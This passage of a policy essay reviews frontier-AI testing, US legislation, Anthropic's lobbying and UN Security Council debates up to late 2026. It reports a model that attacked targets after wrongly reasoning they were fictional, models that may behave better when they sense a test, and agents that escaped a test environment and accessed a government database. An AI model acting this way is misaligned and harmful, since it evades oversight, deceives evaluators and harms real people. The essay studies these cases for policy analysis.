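AISI (2026) reported in October that it had since improved its security, isolation and monitoring. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. This makes the tests safer but slightly less realistic.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is meant to predict how a model will behave outside it, which is difficult if the model can tell when it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July scenario in simulation for the British institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

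Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, and they advise against excusing the model on the ground that it thought nobody was real. This is sensible, since a model that convinces itself its victims are fictional could also do so in real use.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness was the cause, a clean result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. Tests can therefore identify a dangerous model more reliably than they can certify a safe one, which is a problem for Clark's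 hope that companies could earn public trust by passing them.

### Access, power and delay

AISI could run the July test only because two companies gave it their models and let it turn off the filters. A company that dislikes the results can give less access next time. It has reasons to keep cooperating, such as free expert scrutiny and good relations with a government that may regulate it, but these are weakest when a test threatens a valuable product. A legal right of access would remove the need for the company's consent, and the EU included one in its AI Act.

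Even with access, a tester needs someone to act on what it finds. Test results without legal force can still be useful, because publishing them can embarrass a company or warn its customers. They are less useful if the tester stops publishing, as CAISI did. Government testing may then reduce companies' information advantage over officials without informing anyone else.

The call for testing can also become a reason to put off binding rules, because testing is never finished. The United States has come close to this. More than three years after the briefing, its main arrangement with the companies is a voluntary pact from September 2026, for which Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the pact is nonbinding and that its first deadlines came only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House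 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

Clark can fairly reply that he asked for testing as the start of regulation, not a substitute for it. But the EU's experience counts against waiting for mature tests before regulating. The EU passed its law while testing was still immature and left experts to fill in the detail later, and the legal duty gave companies a reason to improve their tests.

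### Anthropic and the danger of capture

Clark presented testing as a protection against regulatory capture, but testing can also lead to capture. Companies know the most about how their models fail, so they are well placed to suggest the tests, and they will naturally suggest ones they can pass. Anthropic's record since 2023 gives some idea of how much this worry applies to Clark's employer.

In March 2024 Anthropic argued publicly for third-party testing of the most powerful systems, with a light burden on small firms. That summer California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on safety plans, audits and liability for the largest models. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI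 opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo the outside testing that Anthropic had called for.

Clark himself had grown warier of strong regulators. In June 2024, he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that he now thought the warnings about GPT-2 had been poorly timed. In 2019 OpenAI, where he worked at the time, had at first partly withheld that language model for fear of misuse. He preferred a few policies that would be sound in many futures, and worried that proposals based on confident predictions of danger hand governments powers they rarely give back.

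The most awkward evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October 2026. It would require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. To block a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. He quoted Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, who expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

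Hashim also praised the draft's provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. There is also a case for involving a court, since an administration could use a blocking power against a company it disliked.

This record doesn't fit David Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain heavy rules that hurt its rivals. The company has supported more regulation than some competitors have, but it has also tried several times to limit what a regulator could do to it, which is closer to ordinary lobbying. Still, a law with self-certified evaluators and no standards would not provide the reliable evaluations Clark asked for.

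### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, seven weeks after a discussion draft. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

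Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, the strongest of the three proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Of all the powers in the three proposals, this one depends most on measurement, because the agency would have to track capabilities closely before it could cap their growth.

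The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. It also warned that a requirement to test before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. The centre would struggle to do so on $10 million a year and without a permanent director. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028, five years after Clark's briefing.

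## AI as a shared task of governments, and what UN bodies did

Clark asked governments to make the development of powerful AI "a shared endeavour", but he didn't say what they should share. At a minimum, they could discuss AI together. They could also appoint experts to assess the evidence for everyone, or agree on testing standards so that a result from London means the same in Nairobi. Verification would go further, letting governments check one another's models and whether promises are being kept. Under joint development, they would build and own the models together, as European states built the CERN physics laboratory.

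Clark's words literally describe joint development, but he probably meant common testing standards and public institutions to apply them, since almost everything else he asked for concerned testing. By December 2026, UN bodies had discussed AI at length and begun some shared scientific work. Most of the work on testing standards took place outside the UN, and no UN body had taken up verification or joint development.

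### The General Assembly's panel and dialogue

In October 2023 Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he had planned before Clark spoke. The body's 39 members came from governments, companies and universities. In their final report in September 2024, they examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, money and training for poorer countries, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency with inspectors, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

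The General Assembly passed three main resolutions on AI in 2024, none of them binding. The United States sponsored one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China sponsored one in July on helping poorer countries build their own capacity. Both passed without a vote. The third, in December, covered AI in the military domain and asked governments for their views.

Governments also adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI. But in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment of the Panel's 40 members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

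The Panel's job is to summarise and analyse existing research without prescribing policy. Its brief on AI agents came out as the Assembly's 2026 session opened. It gave diplomats a common account of OpenAI's summer incident just before the Security Council met to discuss such risks. The Dialogue has produced less. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 as a debate on the social, economic and scientific effects of AI. The Assembly planned yearly sessions, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, but gave the Dialogue no power to make rules.

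Neither body can test a model. The Panel has no right to demand access, so it depends on what companies, academics and national institutes choose to disclose. Clark complained that companies know more about their AI systems than governments do. That gap is wider for the UN than for Britain or the United States, whose testing institutes at least receive models that companies share voluntarily.

Interest in AI has grown much faster than capacity. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation at New York University.

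### The Security Council in 2024 and 2025

The Council repeatedly took up AI, usually because a member wanted to make it the theme of its presidency. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal session in December 2023 on subjects including AI and hate speech, and the United States convened the second formal meeting on AI a year later.

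The briefers on 19 December 2024 were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading advocate of open models, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who has long pressed for public investment in AI research. Guterres warned that AI was outpacing efforts to govern it. The discussion ranged from peacekeeping and economic development to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). It is hard to settle on specific measures in a debate that broad, even when everyone readily agrees on the need for cooperation.

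South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, took up the subject on 24 September 2025, with Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi as briefers. According to the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" (United Nations, 2025). Developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States had itself convened the Council on AI nine months earlier, under Joe Biden.

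On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four recalled the Council's responsibility for peace, promised to keep following what AI meant for it, and said that uses of AI must comply with international law. The statement took no position on how to govern the technology, but only four of the Council's fifteen members signed it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, saw its vagueness as useful because it let interested members watch the risks without first settling whether the Council had any authority over AI.

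### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France narrowed the subject to the safety of frontier AI when it convened ministers in September 2026. The briefers were Bengio and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Council was therefore getting most of its expert advice at this meeting from the industry under discussion, whereas in 2023 Clark had been the only one of three briefers from a company.

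The summer's incidents made the meeting more urgent than the one Clark briefed in 2023. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and report incidents through a shared system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing requires developers to qualify for permission in advance, whereas Clark had asked only that governments be able to check.

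Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. It is doubtful that OpenAI met this demanding standard in the summer, when its agents got out of their test environment.

Delangue, whose company those agents had attacked, instead thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might have stronger systems than defenders, and a handful of firms or states might leave everyone else behind. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and spreading capability through open-source tools. He also warned against science-fiction imagery. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, used such imagery when he compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

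### Amodei's requests and Clark's

Amodei asked for much more than his colleague Clark, who three years earlier had given the Council nothing to vote on. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also called for common global tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security.

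The ban would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden states to develop biological weapons by any method since 1975. In 2004 the Security Council, in resolution 1540, required every country to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. A new agreement would matter mainly if it specified what governments should demand of AI developers, for example that they test models for biological knowledge and guard them against theft. But governments would then need the reliable tests that Clark had said were missing. Enforcement could also be a problem, as it is for the convention, which has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

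Clark wanted governments to check companies. Amodei's call for verification went well beyond that, because he also wanted governments to be able to check each other. A government would have to find out which models another country has, test them, and confirm that the models it tested are the ones in use. A model is a set of files that its owner can quickly copy or alter, so one clean test proves little about the models in use a week later. Neither the US nor China would happily let the other's inspectors near its best models, since the inspectors might learn how the models work or steal them.

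Clark and Amodei largely agreed about common tests. In 2023 Clark said nobody had standards for testing the most advanced systems, and it is discouraging that Amodei was still asking for them in 2026. His company's position was not entirely consistent, since its draft federal bill would have barred the US Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators.

Amodei also gave a central place to loss of control, which Clark had left out. He told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Amodei and Altman both said that power over AI should not end up with one company or country, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. But none of Amodei's three requests would do much to prevent this. A world with a biological weapons ban, inspections and good tests could still have two or three companies supplying most of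 its AI. Clark had argued in the preface to his script that solving safety might not mean much in such a world.

### How the members replied

The United States rejected the direction of the meeting. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. In 2023 the American representative had cited voluntary commitments and, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* noted, warned against using AI to censor or repress people. The representative didn't ask for UN rules then, but didn't treat them as a threat either. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the UN in 2025, respectfully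 but firmly, that it would not dictate American policy.

China again presented itself as a supporter of international cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). In 2023 his predecessor had also talked of a "pause button" and attacked exclusive clubs of rich countries. The Center on International Cooperation described the American and Chinese answers in 2026 as coming from opposite positions. Even so, China risks little by praising cooperation while the United States is sure to block a binding scheme.

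Britain moved closest to Clark's position. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the company heads were right to tell governments that it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a single set of global safety standards. In 2023 Britain had praised various UN efforts without asking for common rules. It still preferred to pursue such rules outside the UN.

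Russia's position changed least. Its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, that each state should decide how to do so at home, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Consensus, strictly applied, gives every government a veto. In 2023 Russia had likewise opposed any supranational body, and had also questioned whether AI belonged on the Council's agenda.

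### Agreements outside the Council

Two days before the meeting, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would be much closer to an agency with powers than anything the Assembly has created.

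The first list of signatories had 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, plus the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the first list included none of the Council's five permanent members. The signatories have some leverage because they can apply such rules to models sold in their own countries, but most have no frontier developer to regulate at home.

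Nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed declaration in Paris on 9 November, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cited the Council meeting among the efforts they were building on. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results in a standard format, and better sharing of information about incidents. Developers agreed to keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

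Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed the Paris Call, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. It is voluntary and contains no penalties. Still, the promise to publish comparable test results is closer to what Clark asked for than anything else governments agreed to after 2023.

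On 26 September, after Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington, the United States and China announced their own regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compared the two governments' texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

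Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But the sentence announcing the channel doesn't define an incident or commit either side to report one. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement on the visit gave few details. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

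The channel resembles the incident notification that Amodei had requested three days before the announcement, but his request didn't cause it, since the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that the two governments were discussing a "notification mechanism". The US government evidently objects more to giving other countries a say in international arrangements on AI than to the arrangements themselves.

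### Whether the Council could do more

Two weeks before the September meeting, the Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report on how the Council itself works. It concluded that the Council knows about AI but is "institutionally unwired" to deal with it, and identified five gaps.

- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on the risks of AI.
- It doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries and conflicts.
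- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
- It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The gap over Article 39 matters most for the Council's powers. Before the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly before, applying it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. A runaway AI agent that disabled hospitals in several countries might qualify too, but the Council would have to decide that during the crisis, with no agreed test and possibly without knowing whose agent it was.

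The report suggested using existing tools, including recurring briefings on AI and experts who could monitor violations involving technology. It did not recommend a new body, because the permanent members would have to agree on one and currently don't. The same disagreement rules out, for now, the working group that Zeng proposed in 2023.

Some critics would say that even this effort is misplaced. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* pointed to the irony of a Council whose permanent membership dates from 1945 taking on technologies that change faster than diplomats can agree. Brazil and Ghana had made a similar objection in 2023. The veto is a greater obstacle, because the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each block any resolution that would restrain their own companies.

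These are good reasons not to make the Council a regulator or a testing agency. They are weaker objections to narrow measures aimed at people whom all five permanent members fear. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because no permanent member wanted terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction, and an equivalent for AI-assisted biological weapons might pass for the same reason. Regular briefings from the Scientific Panel would need even less agreement, and the Council's members could then rely less on AI companies to explain AI to them.
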